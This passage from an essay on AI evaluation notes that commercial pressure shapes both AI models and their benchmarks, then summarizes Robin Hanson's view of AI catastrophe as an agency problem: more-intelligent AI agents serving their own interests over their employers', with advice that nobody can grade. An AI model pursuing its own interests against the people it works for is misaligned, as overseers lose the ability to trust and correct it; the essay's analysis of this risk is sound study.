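Dantzig also had an easy case, because he could see that the vinegar was a mistake without drinking it. And he had no stake in the result, whereas Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that the same competitive pressures produce both AI models and the measurements used to check them. Still, published guessing rates fell sharply within a year, so commercial pressure can sometimes support a better measure once buyers know about it.

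In his reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treats the scenario as an agency problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who works for you to serve your interests instead of their own. People have long hired doctors and lawyers who know far more than they do. Hanson points out that models with fallible employers and perfectly rational employees don't predict huge extra losses for the employers. But these models rarely include workers who are more intelligent than their employers, and they often assume courts and contracts that can deter bad behavior. It is much harder to write a contract for advice that nobody will ever be able to grade than one that ties a builder's pay to whether the roof leaks next winter.
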